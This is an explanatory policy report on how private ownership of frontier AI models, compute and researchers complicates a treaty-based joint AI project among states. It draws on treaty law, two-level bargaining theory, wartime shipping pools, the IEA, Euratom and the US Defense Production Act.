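# Private AI companies as an obstacle to a shared AI project between states

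## What would governments pool, and who owns it now?

A joint AI project is an AI development program that two or more governments sponsor and oversee. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a proposal from the research organization Forethought, uses a similar definition. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Supporters hope that a joint project would slow the race among developers and keep any one country from controlling the result. Governments supplied the money and equipment for older shared projects, such as the CERN physics laboratory near Geneva. In AI, however, private companies, chiefly American ones, own the most capable systems and most of the computers behind them, and employ most of the people who develop them.

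Suppose that a US president signs a treaty with Britain, Japan and the Netherlands to build advanced AI together. The president offers Claude, Anthropic's model family, as the American contribution, along with the researchers who trained it and the data centers where it runs. But the president doesn't own any of these, and the models belong to Anthropic, a company controlled by its seven founders. Amazon and Google rent the company its chips, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The researchers can resign. To deliver on the treaty, the president needs either the cooperation of people who did not sign it or a lawful way to compel them.

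A frontier company is a firm that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. Compute means the chips and data centers used to train and run models. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people and teams have but nobody has written down, such as a sense of which promising experiment will fail when it is scaled up a hundredfold. To pool an asset is to place it under shared direction, with or without a change of owner.

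Designs for a joint project differ in how much a government would have to deliver. Forethought's design is modeled on Intelsat, the treaty organization that ran the first global satellite network, and would contract development out to companies. Haydn Belfield proposes a partnership between allied governments and the companies. Under Nick Bostrom's open global investment, private companies would keep the work and sell shares to governments and investors around the world. Others would set up a public laboratory like CERN, or a global project under the United Nations. A joint project might also grow out of a national one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a US National Project, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. Barnett and Scher think this is unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a halt, but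 one of their open research questions is how such a project could bring in other developers, domestic and foreign.

### The inputs, one by one

| Input | Who owns it | Who could hand it over | What hold a government already has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The company that trained the model | The few employees with access to the files and the keys | Slight; mostly testing that companies agree to |
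| Written training methods | The company, as trade secrets | Management | Slight |
| Staff and their tacit knowledge | Nobody | The staff themselves, by choosing to work for the project | Visas, security clearances |
| Data | The company, publishers, users and contractors, in a mixture | The company, within the terms of its licenses | Ownership of public records and scientific data |
| Chips | Cloud companies, financiers, some frontier companies | Whoever operates the building they sit in | Export controls; control of chipmaking equipment in a few states |
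| Data centers | Cloud companies, developers, some frontier companies | The owner or operator | Permits, land, jurisdiction over the site |
| Power | Utilities and private generators | Utilities and grid operators | Strong: regulation, licensing, sometimes public ownership |

Weights are the easiest of these to move. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Weights also become outdated quickly. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by early November its successor, GPT-6 Astra, was the company's most capable general-purpose model, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). A government that had obtained the June weights for its partners would have had a superseded model within about five months.

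The ability to make the next model is worth more over time than an existing model, and it is harder to hand over. Barnett and Scher treat the security of weights and the security of algorithmic secrets as separate problems, and the same split applies to sharing. Management can copy code, training recipes and records of past experiments onto a disk, but not the judgment of the people who wrote them. At Anthropic, some of those people are also owners. The founders include the company's chief science officer, chief architect and chief compute officer, and ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) put the stake that each founder would keep after the listing at more than $17 billion. A government salary would give them little incentive to move. Forethought expects that some of the best American researchers would be reluctant to join a government project, though it thinks an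 international one would recruit them more easily. Foreign governments also have leverage over staffing. Forethought's list of pressures that allies could apply to Washington includes barring their citizens from US-based AI projects.

A frontier company's training data mixes text from the open web, material licensed from publishers, conversations with users and work it paid contractors to write. A license that lets one company train on a newspaper's archive might not let a consortium of states do so. Governments own public health records, scientific measurements and classified material that the companies lack, but the law may limit how they can use them.

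Chips have a longer chain of owners. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Forethought counts the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as essential semiconductor supply countries and would make them founding members, noting that they could threaten to withhold the equipment. Allies would therefore bring leverage to a joint project, even though none of them has an AI company to match the leading American ones.

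Other companies own and finance chips that Anthropic uses. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found in Anthropic's filings that Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips, has taken $42 billion of notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, which compounds instead of falling due in cash. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, "regardless of actual usage." Anthropic warns its investors that the cloud companies may put their own computing needs, or those of Anthropic's competitors, ahead of Anthropic's. A joint project that acquired Claude would hold the weights but still need Amazon or Google to run them at scale.

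The totals depend on what is counted. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's future compute and infrastructure leases at $417 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed reading of the first public filing, puts all the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Two weeks later, the updated prospectus showed nearly $900 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*). OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data center commitments in July, according to Deutscher. These are promises to pay over many years, so they are a better measure of how committed the companies are to their suppliers than of what has been built so far.

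Of the resources in the table, governments have the most control over electrical power. They license plants, regulate grids and decide on land use, and Forethought suggests that a state backing a joint project could commission power stations, waive environmental restrictions or redirect supply. Controlling electricity lets a state slow a company down or speed it up, but it doesn't give the state the company's training methods. In general, a government's control weakens as one moves up the table from power to weights, so it is much more able to obstruct a frontier company than to contribute one to a joint project.

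### Who owns the frontier companies

Five American companies matter most. Their legal forms differ widely, but in each, one person or a small group makes the final decisions.

| Company | Legal form | Who controls it | Main source of compute | Valuation and listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Seven founders, through one special share; a trust elects most directors | Amazon and Google | $1.5 trillion; on the Nasdaq since November 19, 2026 |
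| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board | Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers | $1.25 trillion in a November 2026 funding round; plans to list in 2027 |
| Google DeepMind | Division of Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through shares with extra votes | Google's own | No separate valuation; Alphabet has traded since 2004 |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | Elon Musk | Largely its own | SpaceX listed in June 2026 at $1.75 trillion |
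| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes | Largely its own | Has traded since 2012 |

Anthropic's listing disclosed more about its structure than any rival's. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. In November it sold shares at $83 each and raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut in US history, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). It has five classes of common stock and offered the public only one of them, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board, and a single share of another class gives the founders 50.1% of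 the vote on general shareholder matters, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). On those matters, the founders could outvote an investor who had bought every share in the offering.

In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and the trust takes over only once enough founders have left. The seven founders could in principle agree with a government to join a shared project without the consent of Amazon, which owns 14.6% of the company, or Google, which owns 13.4%, because both hold non-voting stock. Amazon and Google instead have influence through the chips and their role as sales channels. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, by Lichtenberg's account.

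The headline valuation, and so any estimate of what the company would cost, depends on which shares are counted. Before the final pricing, Dina reported about $1.4 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which counts every share that stock options and similar promises could create. Without those shares, the figure was closer to $1 trillion.

Ownership and control are even more clearly separate at OpenAI. Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026) gives the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation 26% and Microsoft 27%, yet only the foundation appoints the board. Both percentages date from the company's 2025 restructuring and are now too high. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, at a value of $730 billion before the investment. By March the round had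 reached $122 billion. Its investors must have received about a seventh of the company, which alone would reduce a 26% holding to about 22%. The foundation also has rights to further shares. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values those rights at $26.8 billion and the whole holding at $167 billion at the end of 2025, when OpenAI was worth far less than it is now. A charity therefore holds the decisive vote over one of the two or three most advanced AI developers in the world, and a president who wanted OpenAI in a joint project would be asking its directors to reconcile the request with the charity's mission.

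The same few technology companies own stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon owns roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times figure cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, and has a much larger stake in Anthropic. Nvidia, Microsoft and TSMC have also invested in both. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, notes that none of these stakes amounts to control, and suspects that the investors stop short of it only to avoid attention from regulators. Because ownership overlaps, a government deal with one frontier company would also affect its rival's suppliers and part-owners.

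The other three companies raise a different difficulty because their AI work is part of a larger business. Google DeepMind has no shares of its own and uses Alphabet's chips, data centers and advertising income. A government that wanted only DeepMind would have to separate it from Alphabet, which also runs the world's leading search engine. xAI, which makes the Grok models, became part of SpaceX in early 2026, and Musk controls SpaceX. The US government relies on SpaceX's rockets to launch astronauts and military satellites, so each has something the other needs. Meta funds its models with income from its social networks, and Zuckerberg can outvote all other shareholders combined.

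Foreign states already hold stakes in AI companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in OpenAI and xAI, the Qatar Investment Authority in xAI and Anthropic, and Singapore's sovereign fund GIC in Anthropic. These are minority stakes without control, but a treaty that moved a company's assets into a project among, say, the United States and nine close allies would still affect the property of governments outside it. American public bodies also have a financial interest. *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* (Hornstein) reports that some of the largest state pension plans stood to gain from Anthropic's listing, and index funds will put the shares in ordinary retirement accounts. Such a stake gives a state a reason to care about the share price but no access to the models.

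### Private and public money

Governments that do not own the assets might build their own, but the sums involved make this hard. For every dollar that the US government allocates to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a program that lends compute and data to academic researchers, the private sector invests roughly $23,000 in AI. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) takes this ratio from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The comparison is somewhat unfair because NAIRR is small and Washington also funds AI research in other ways. A broader measure is federal spending on non-defense AI research and development. A national commission had called for $32 billion by fiscal year 2026, and the government provided about $3 billion.

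The gap is wide even on the broader measure. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google and Amazon, spread evenly over their terms, come to about $28 billion a year. That is more than eight times the federal figure, and it is only part of what one company spends on compute. Anthropic's stock market debut raised about twenty-five times as much as the government spent. The company's widely cited net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 should be left out of this comparison. ABC News took it as a sign of how much Anthropic was spending, but Mowshowitz traces it to an accounting rule that made the company mark up notes that investors could convert into stock as its value rose. By his count, Anthropic's cash flow in those months was positive, and it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

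Training frontier models is also becoming more expensive. Forethought projects that on current trends the largest single training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and concedes that governments may find it politically difficult to put that much into one project. It adds that they could help without paying the full cost, for instance by committing in advance to buy very large numbers of chips, which would give manufacturers the confidence to expand. That would increase the world's supply of compute, but the methods and the people would still be at the companies.

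### Models that governments have not seen

All of this assumes that a government knows what the companies have. Frontier companies use models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them, so the best publicly available system is a poor guide to the best one that exists. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that companies may not always disclose what their internal models can do, which leaves the government unsure how capable the most advanced models are. They propose a quarterly federal survey of frontier companies that would cover models in internal use.

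The gap makes bargaining over a joint project awkward. If the treaty obliged the United States to contribute "the most capable American model," the company would know which model that was, but the president would know only what the company had told officials, and the partner states only what the president had told them. A company that resented the arrangement could hand over its best public model and keep a better one in its own research program to help build the next. A survey like the one Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest would narrow the gap, although it too would rely on the companies' own answers unless officials could test the models themselves. According to Mowshowitz's account of its filing, Anthropic is prepared to accept outside evaluators inside the company. Such evaluators can learn more than officials could from a survey, but only at the companies that let them in.

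## Can a government promise what it does not own?

Governments regularly make promises about property they do not own. A trade agreement changes what importers pay, and a climate agreement changes what power companies may burn. Governments can make such promises because they have jurisdiction, or legal authority, over the owners. The US government does not own Claude, but Congress can pass laws that bind Anthropic, the American company that does.

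Jurisdiction and ownership give different powers. The owner of a model can run it, improve it, sell it or delete it. A government with authority over the owner can license, tax and inspect its business, forbid some activities, and sometimes take the property and pay for it. Jurisdiction may be enough to stop companies from training rival models in secret, but a joint project would also need somebody to train the next model.

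### How treaties reach private companies

A treaty between states binds only those states, so a government can breach one but a company cannot. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, states must perform their treaties in good faith (Article 26) and may not use their own law as an excuse for failing to do so (Article 27). Article 46 makes a narrow exception for a state whose consent plainly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may make treaties. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. If a president promised Claude to Britain in a treaty and an American court blocked the transfer, the United States would still be in breach. Britain could demand compensation or suspend its own obligations, but neither remedy would give it Claude.

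States therefore back their promises about private conduct with domestic law. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, reprinted in *Treaties and Principles on Outer Space* (United Nations, 2002), makes a state internationally responsible for national activities in space, including those of private bodies, and requires private activities to have its authorization and continuing supervision. Article VIII gives the state that registers a spacecraft jurisdiction and control over it, but registration does not change who owns it. The US government is thus answerable to other states for SpaceX's rockets, and it licenses their launches. No treaty makes it similarly answerable for the same company's Grok models.

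The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further into private business. Article VII requires each member state to pass laws that prohibit individuals and companies from making or using chemical weapons, and to set up a national authority to deal with the international inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, says they cover private chemical firms as well as government sites. Governments were slow to pass these laws. The convention took effect in 1997, and OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) recounts that in November 2005 its members were still pressing the states that had not met their Article VII duties. A joint AI project could not wait eight years for its members' parliaments. Under both treaties, private firms also have only to refrain from certain acts and accept supervision,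 and no government has to hand over a firm's rockets or chemists.

How much a government risks by promising more depends on the wording. International lawyers distinguish obligations of result, which a state breaches if the promised outcome does not occur, from obligations of conduct, which it breaches only by not trying hard enough. According to the American Society of International Law, the International Court of Justice relied on this distinction in its advisory opinion on climate change, adopted unanimously on July 23, 2025. *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, says that a state under an obligation of conduct acts wrongfully if it fails to use all the means at its disposal. *ICJ advisory opinion on States' climate-related obligations*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, adds that the court endorsed an earlier view from the law of the sea that such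 duties of diligence matter most where private parties carry out most of the activity. Private companies carry out most frontier AI development.

A treaty clause might read "the United States shall give the project access to the most capable American model." If Anthropic's researchers refused to cooperate, Washington would be in breach. If the clause read "shall use all means at its disposal to secure access," Washington would be in breach only if it had left some means untried. The second wording is still demanding, because those means include new legislation and very large sums of money. But partners would find it hard to prove that Washington had not tried, and they might meet all their own obligations without getting access to the model.

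### Which promises could a government keep?

The promises that a joint project would need differ in how many people have to cooperate before a government can keep them.

| Promise to the partners | What keeping it takes at home | Who could prevent it | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier training outside the project | A licensing law and inspections | Legislature, courts | Result |
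| Compute for the project | Purchase, lease or requisition | Legislature, courts, chip suppliers | Result, with time to build |
| Access to an existing model | A license, a purchase or a compulsory transfer | Company, legislature, courts | Result, once the company agrees or the law is settled |
| The next frontier model | A capable team that wants to build it | The researchers, one by one | Effort |

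A government could ban frontier training outside the project through regulation alone. Forethought would require members to prohibit all such training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a government could enforce this control without owning anything. Companies would first have to notify regulators of large training runs, and later get approval for them. Auditors would receive usage reports from the largest data centers, and under one proposal they would also send a cryptographic challenge to randomly selected chips. A chip that did not respond in time might be in use for an undeclared run. Any company that refused oversight would lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

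Belfield thinks this is workable because so few firms are involved, perhaps five to ten of the world's largest. Many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the international nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The scheme depends on frontier training continuing to need enormous concentrations of chips. Belfield concedes that the scheme would lose much of its appeal if better algorithms reduced the compute needed, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. The ban would also cost the companies the business of building successors to their own models, and they would surely sue.

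A government needs more than a rule to secure compute, but it can pay for it or requisition it, whereas staff can resign. Forethought's design also reduces how much the partners would have to take on trust, because it puts half of the project's data centers in the United States and spreads the rest among the other founding members. Each of those governments would have authority over the data centers on its own soil, whatever happened in Washington.

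Know-how is the hardest thing for a government to deliver. It can forbid researchers to take trade secrets to a rival, but the US Constitution's ban on involuntary servitude prevents it from ordering civilians to keep working for a private laboratory. Researchers who stay can still withhold their best ideas. The ban on training outside the project might help, because people who wanted to work on frontier models could lawfully do so only there. Forethought also expects researchers to accept burdensome security rules more readily from an international project than from a national one. But this is a prediction about how a few thousand people would react, and a treaty cannot guarantee it.

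### Bargaining at two tables

In political science, the standard account of promises that depend on people who did not make them is Putnam's (1988) two-level game. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* describes international negotiation as a game in which a leader bargains with foreign counterparts at one table and with domestic groups whose support the deal needs at another. A concession that makes sense at the first table may be ruinous at the second. A leader's "win-set" is the set of all agreements that would win enough support at home, and two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

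Putnam uses the word "ratification" for any domestic decision that a deal needs before anyone can carry it out, not just a Senate vote. His example is a debtor country whose government agrees to an austerity program with the International Monetary Fund. If labor unions withhold the cooperation the program requires, ratification has failed, even though no parliament has voted. Frontier companies would be in the same position as those unions. Anthropic's founders, the cloud companies that run its models and the researchers who train them have no formal vote on a treaty, but each could prevent a president from carrying it out.

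Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government could keep its word but decides not to, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot deliver what it promised. Private industry has caused involuntary defection before. Around 1970, Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, promised President Nixon that Japan would limit its textile exports, but he could not keep the promise because the Japanese textile industry resisted.

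Much of the design work on joint projects addresses deliberate betrayal. Forethought would give the leaders of every founding member access to switches that shut down the project's data centers. It would also encrypt the model weights and divide them so that decrypting them required two-thirds of the founding members. These measures guard against an American government that seizes the finished system for itself, but they don't help if the government sincerely wants to contribute a frontier team and the team has left.

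At the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, the negotiators worried a great deal about this second danger. Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and Jimmy Carter promised to lift price controls on domestic oil, which Congress had been resisting. Afterward Carter told reporters that each leader had been careful not to promise more than he could deliver. Germany and Japan carried out their parts more than six months before Carter acted. In April 1979, while opponents in Congress were still blocking the change, he began to lift the controls by administrative decision. He kept his promise because he had the power to act without his opponents' consent. Likewise, an American negotiator should first find out what existing law allows, and promise that.

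Domestic opposition can also help a negotiator. Putnam credits the economist Thomas Schelling with observing that a negotiator who visibly cannot concede is in a strong position. During the Panama Canal talks, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. An American negotiating a joint AI project could likewise tell Japan that Anthropic's founders would never work for a body in which the United States had less than the 52% of votes that Forethought proposes. If Japan believed this, it might accept less.

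The companies' reluctance could win Washington better terms, but it would make an agreement less likely. The fewer deals that could win approval at home, the greater the chance that none would be acceptable to the other states. Citing the companies' reluctance also gives partners a reason for suspicion, because a government that has changed its mind can pretend that its companies will not let it proceed, and Putnam notes that outsiders may be unable to tell the difference. A sensible partner would ask to see the companies' signed consent before making concessions. When partners already doubt that the Americans can deliver, a negotiator who dwells on the companies' stubbornness may persuade them not to join.

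### An illustrative calculation

A few moderate doubts can be enough to stop a deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Japan must pay 40 units in advance for access to an American frontier model and its future versions. The access would be worth 100 units to Japan, and it would not get its money back if the arrangement fell through. Japan breaks even when the chance of delivery is 40 ÷ 100, or 40%.

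Congress, the courts and the company's key staff could each prevent delivery. Suppose the chances that they cooperate are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, respectively. If these are independent, the chance that all three cooperate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.448, or about 45%. Japan can then expect to gain 4.8 units and should accept. If the staff's figure falls to 0.6, the chance of delivery falls to 0.384, or about 38%. Japan can then expect to lose 1.6 units and should refuse, although each group is still more likely than not to cooperate.

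The assumption of independence is doubtful. Without it, the original figures allow any chance of delivery between 30% and 70%, depending on how often the refusals coincide. They could coincide because of a common cause, such as whether there is an international crisis. If the odds of a crisis are even, Congress, the courts and staff might go along with chances of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.85 in a crisis, and 0.65, 0.65 and 0.35 in calm times. The averages are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, the same figures that earlier meant Japan should decline the deal. But the chance of delivery is now about 46%, because the groups tend to cooperate in the same circumstances, so Japan should accept.

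Passing a law that forces the company to take part can also make its staff less likely to cooperate. Even if the courts upheld the law, researchers who would have joined willingly might resign in protest. The estimate for staff cooperation should therefore assume that the law has passed and survived in court. If Congress and the courts are independent of each other, the chance of getting that far is 0.64, so the chance that staff then cooperate must be at least 0.625 for the overall chance of delivery to reach 0.4. If a president made the law harsher to help it through Congress, that overall chance could fall.

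Better terms would protect Japan more reliably than better forecasts. If it paid 10 units on signing and the other 30 only on delivery, a one-in-seven chance of delivery would be enough to break even. Partial delivery would also help. Suppose the existing weights alone were worth 20 to Japan, and it would receive them even if the staff refused to work on later versions. With a 0.6 chance that the staff agree, the expected value of the deal would rise from 38.4 to about 43.5, back above the price of 40.

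### Ships, oil and nuclear fuel

States have shared privately owned assets before, most ambitiously in the First World War. By 1917 German submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than the Allies could replace them. *Allied Shipping Control* (Salter, 1921) reports that Britain lost an average of 24 ocean-going ships a month in 1916 and 80 a month in the first half of 1917. By the end of 1917 Britain, France and Italy together had 18 million tons of shipping, down from 24.5 million before the war. Salter ran Britain's ship requisitioning and was secretary of the Allied Maritime Transport Council, which coordinated the Allies' merchant fleets in 1918.

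Private firms owned most of these ships, and the British government had already taken control of British ones in stages, which 1914-1918-online's *Sea transport and supply* describes. The Admiralty began to requisition ships as soon as the war broke out, and the government later set official charter payments, known as Blue Book rates. From the end of 1915 a committee licensed voyages by ships that had not been requisitioned. By July 1917, according to a trade journal's summary in the archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes, every British vessel over 500 tons needed a license for each voyage. The owners kept their ships, and the government agreed when the leading companies insisted on deciding how to load and run them. Cunard managed 180 liners on the Atlantic, many of which belonged to other companies. Joseph Maclay, the first official with power over the whole merchant fleet, was a partner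 in a Glasgow shipping firm.

Sharing between states came last. At a conference in Paris in November 1917, some delegates wanted an international board with full executive power over a common pool of ships. The conference rejected this, as Salter explains, because Britain and America in particular were unlikely to give absolute power over their ships to a board that could outvote them. The delegates also feared that such a board would lose touch with the offices that ran the ships. Each government kept command of its own fleet and sent ministers or special delegates to the council. These representatives agreed where ships should go, and each had to make sure his own government carried out the agreement. A permanent staff compared the countries' import needs.

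In the first full month of the arrangement, the Allies sent Italy 625,000 tons of coal, compared with the roughly 440,000 tons a month it had received in 1917. According to 1914-1918-online, Britain supplied 72% of the Allied shipping available for imports in the summer of 1918, but only 57% of the total was carrying imports to Britain. The difference, about 2.3 million tons, served the other Allies. But the United States refused to join a proposed Allied committee for dividing up chartered neutral ships, according to papers in the U.S. Department of State's *Representation of the United States on the Allied Maritime Transport Council*. The council lost its authority after the armistice and broke up in April 1919. Salter concluded that only war could have driven the arrangement.

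This arrangement could work for compute. A government could direct a private data center to serve the joint project, pay the owner a fixed rate and leave the owner's engineers in charge, much as Britain did with Cunard. It would work badly for model weights, because Britain could recall a ship it had sent to Italy, but it is nearly impossible to take back a file that a partner has copied. Shipping also had many experienced crews and managers, whereas a frontier AI company may depend on a few hundred people whose methods nobody outside has learned. Britain lent ships on condition that it was satisfied with how its allies used their own, but Salter admits that it knew too little about their cargo needs to enforce this condition properly. Partners in an AI project would know even less about the models that a company keeps in-house.

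In 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, sixteen countries took a lighter approach by signing the Agreement on an International Energy Program, which established the International Energy Agency. Members promised to hold emergency stocks, cut consumption in a crisis and share oil under a formula if the group, or any one member, lost at least 7% of its normal supply. Most of the oil belonged to private companies, and even governments that held shares in those companies could not count on getting it. The British government owned about half of BP in 1973, but the company refused when the prime minister, Edward Heath, asked it to put British customers first during the embargo.

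The agreement therefore gave the companies a part in running the system. In an emergency they would voluntarily reroute their own tankers, with industry experts working alongside the agency's staff, and governments would issue orders only if that failed. Competing companies would have to compare their supplies and divide up deliveries, which antitrust law would normally punish. The US Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 gave American companies a legal defense against antitrust and breach-of-contract claims when they acted under government-approved plans, and required antitrust officials to monitor their meetings. It also let the president compel companies to take part in the sharing.

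It is uncertain how well the formula would have worked. Sweden asked the agency to activate it in 1979, but the agency did not, and through 2024 the members had never used it. In later crises they released emergency stocks, which they either owned or could order companies to sell. A barrel of oil can replace another of similar quality, so money can make up for a cargo that a company sends to Sweden. Claude and GPT-6 Astra are not interchangeable, and a company that shares its training methods loses its lead permanently. The antitrust protection, however, would carry over almost unchanged. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pooled their research for a joint project, or agreed to halt competing training runs, they would want the same kind of defense before their engineers met.

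Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, went as far as common ownership. Article 86 of its 1957 treaty makes special fissile material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Community, even when a private company produces or imports it. Article 87 gives the company an unlimited right to use and consume the material it lawfully holds, provided it follows the treaty's safety and inspection rules. If a company breaks the inspection rules, Euratom can take away its material or, if the company's own government agrees, put it under outside administrators for up to four months. The system excludes material for military use, so France could build nuclear weapons with plutonium that Euratom did not own.

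The founders could agree to this partly because Europe had very little commercial nuclear industry in 1957, so few owners stood to lose by it. The United States, the main source of enriched uranium, did not allow private ownership of such material at home until 1964. Frontier AI companies already have shareholders who value their models in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Models would also be harder to account for than plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and check against the records, because copies of a file cannot be weighed. Common ownership would be easiest to introduce for models that the joint project itself trains, since no company would have a claim to them.

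## What legal power does the US government have over its AI companies?

Carter could lift the oil price controls because the law already let him, but a president who promised another country a frontier model would have less legal authority to rely on. Under existing statutes, the US government can question AI companies, put its orders ahead of other customers', and exclude a company from federal contracts. No statute clearly allows it to make a company give its models and methods to another country.

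Most of these powers don't change who owns a company. Soft nationalization means growing government control of a company that stays privately owned. People who expect it argue that a government rarely wants an owner's full control. It may want to see test results, block certain customers from using a model and guarantee its own access during a war, and it can get each of these through a separate rule or contract as its concerns grow. Seizing Alphabet would cost far more and would disrupt businesses unrelated to national security. One objection is that this argument treats AI as an ordinary industry. A government that believed superhuman AI was a year away might consider the legal and financial obstacles to a takeover minor.

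The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that control will tighten in three stages. In the first, the government learns what companies are doing through reporting rules, model evaluations and disclosure of large computer clusters. In the second, it requires its permission for some training runs and releases. In the third, it draws the companies into its own operations, with classified development work, secure facilities for selected models and government direction of some computing capacity. Formal nationalization would become a serious option only if those stages failed or a crisis struck. An executive order of June 2026, which rejected licensing and set up a voluntary 30-day arrangement for companies to give agencies early access to new models, belongs to the first stage. A joint project would need at least the third stage, because the first two only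 let officials inspect or delay what the companies build.

### Information, agreements and money

Most of the relevant powers come from the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, to let the president direct private production for national defense. Three of its seven original titles are still in force, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes each.

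Title VII contains the mildest powers, which let the government demand information from companies. In 2023, President Biden issued an order under it that made developers of the largest models report their training runs, their safety test results, and who held the model weights and how they protected them. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. With a new order, a president could learn about models that the companies had not released, but the reports would be harder to share with partner states. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may disclose its information only after the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defense.

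Title VII also allows competing companies to cooperate under government-sponsored voluntary agreements. Companies that follow an approved agreement get legal defenses much like those Congress gave American oil companies in 1975. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used such an agreement to coordinate medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, and the Maritime Administration has a standing one with shipping lines. Frontier companies could use one for a joint project if they agreed to take part. The title also provides for a reserve of industry executives who volunteer for government service in an emergency, which is one of the few legal ways to bring tacit knowledge into a public project.

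Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president make or guarantee loans and commit to buying goods in advance to expand production that national defense requires. Forethought's idea of promising to buy huge numbers of chips would fit this title well. The government uses Title III regularly. For example, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries in October. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027.

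That request is slightly larger than Anthropic's average yearly commitment to Google and Amazon. But the Pentagon wants much of the money for chemicals, minerals, missiles and munitions. Congress must also pass a law to allow purchases or subsidies of more than $50 million for a single industrial shortfall. If Congress agreed, Title III could pay for some of a joint project's chips and power supply. The funding would not give the government any claim to the research of companies that used those chips or that power.

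### Orders that a company must accept

Title I is the part of the Defense Production Act that lets the government compel companies to act. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) divides it into two powers. The first lets the president require a company to fill a defense order before its other orders. Agencies use this power routinely, including for software. If it were applied to Anthropic, the government would get the same Claude that other customers buy, but would get it before them.

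The second power is much broader. The president can require a company to accept a contract it doesn't want, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. During the Korean War, officials used allocation to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. They have rarely used it since, apart from redirecting medical supplies and vaccines during the pandemic, so courts have had few chances to define its limits. The maximum fine for willfully disobeying an order is $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier company, but its chief executive could also face up to a year in prison.

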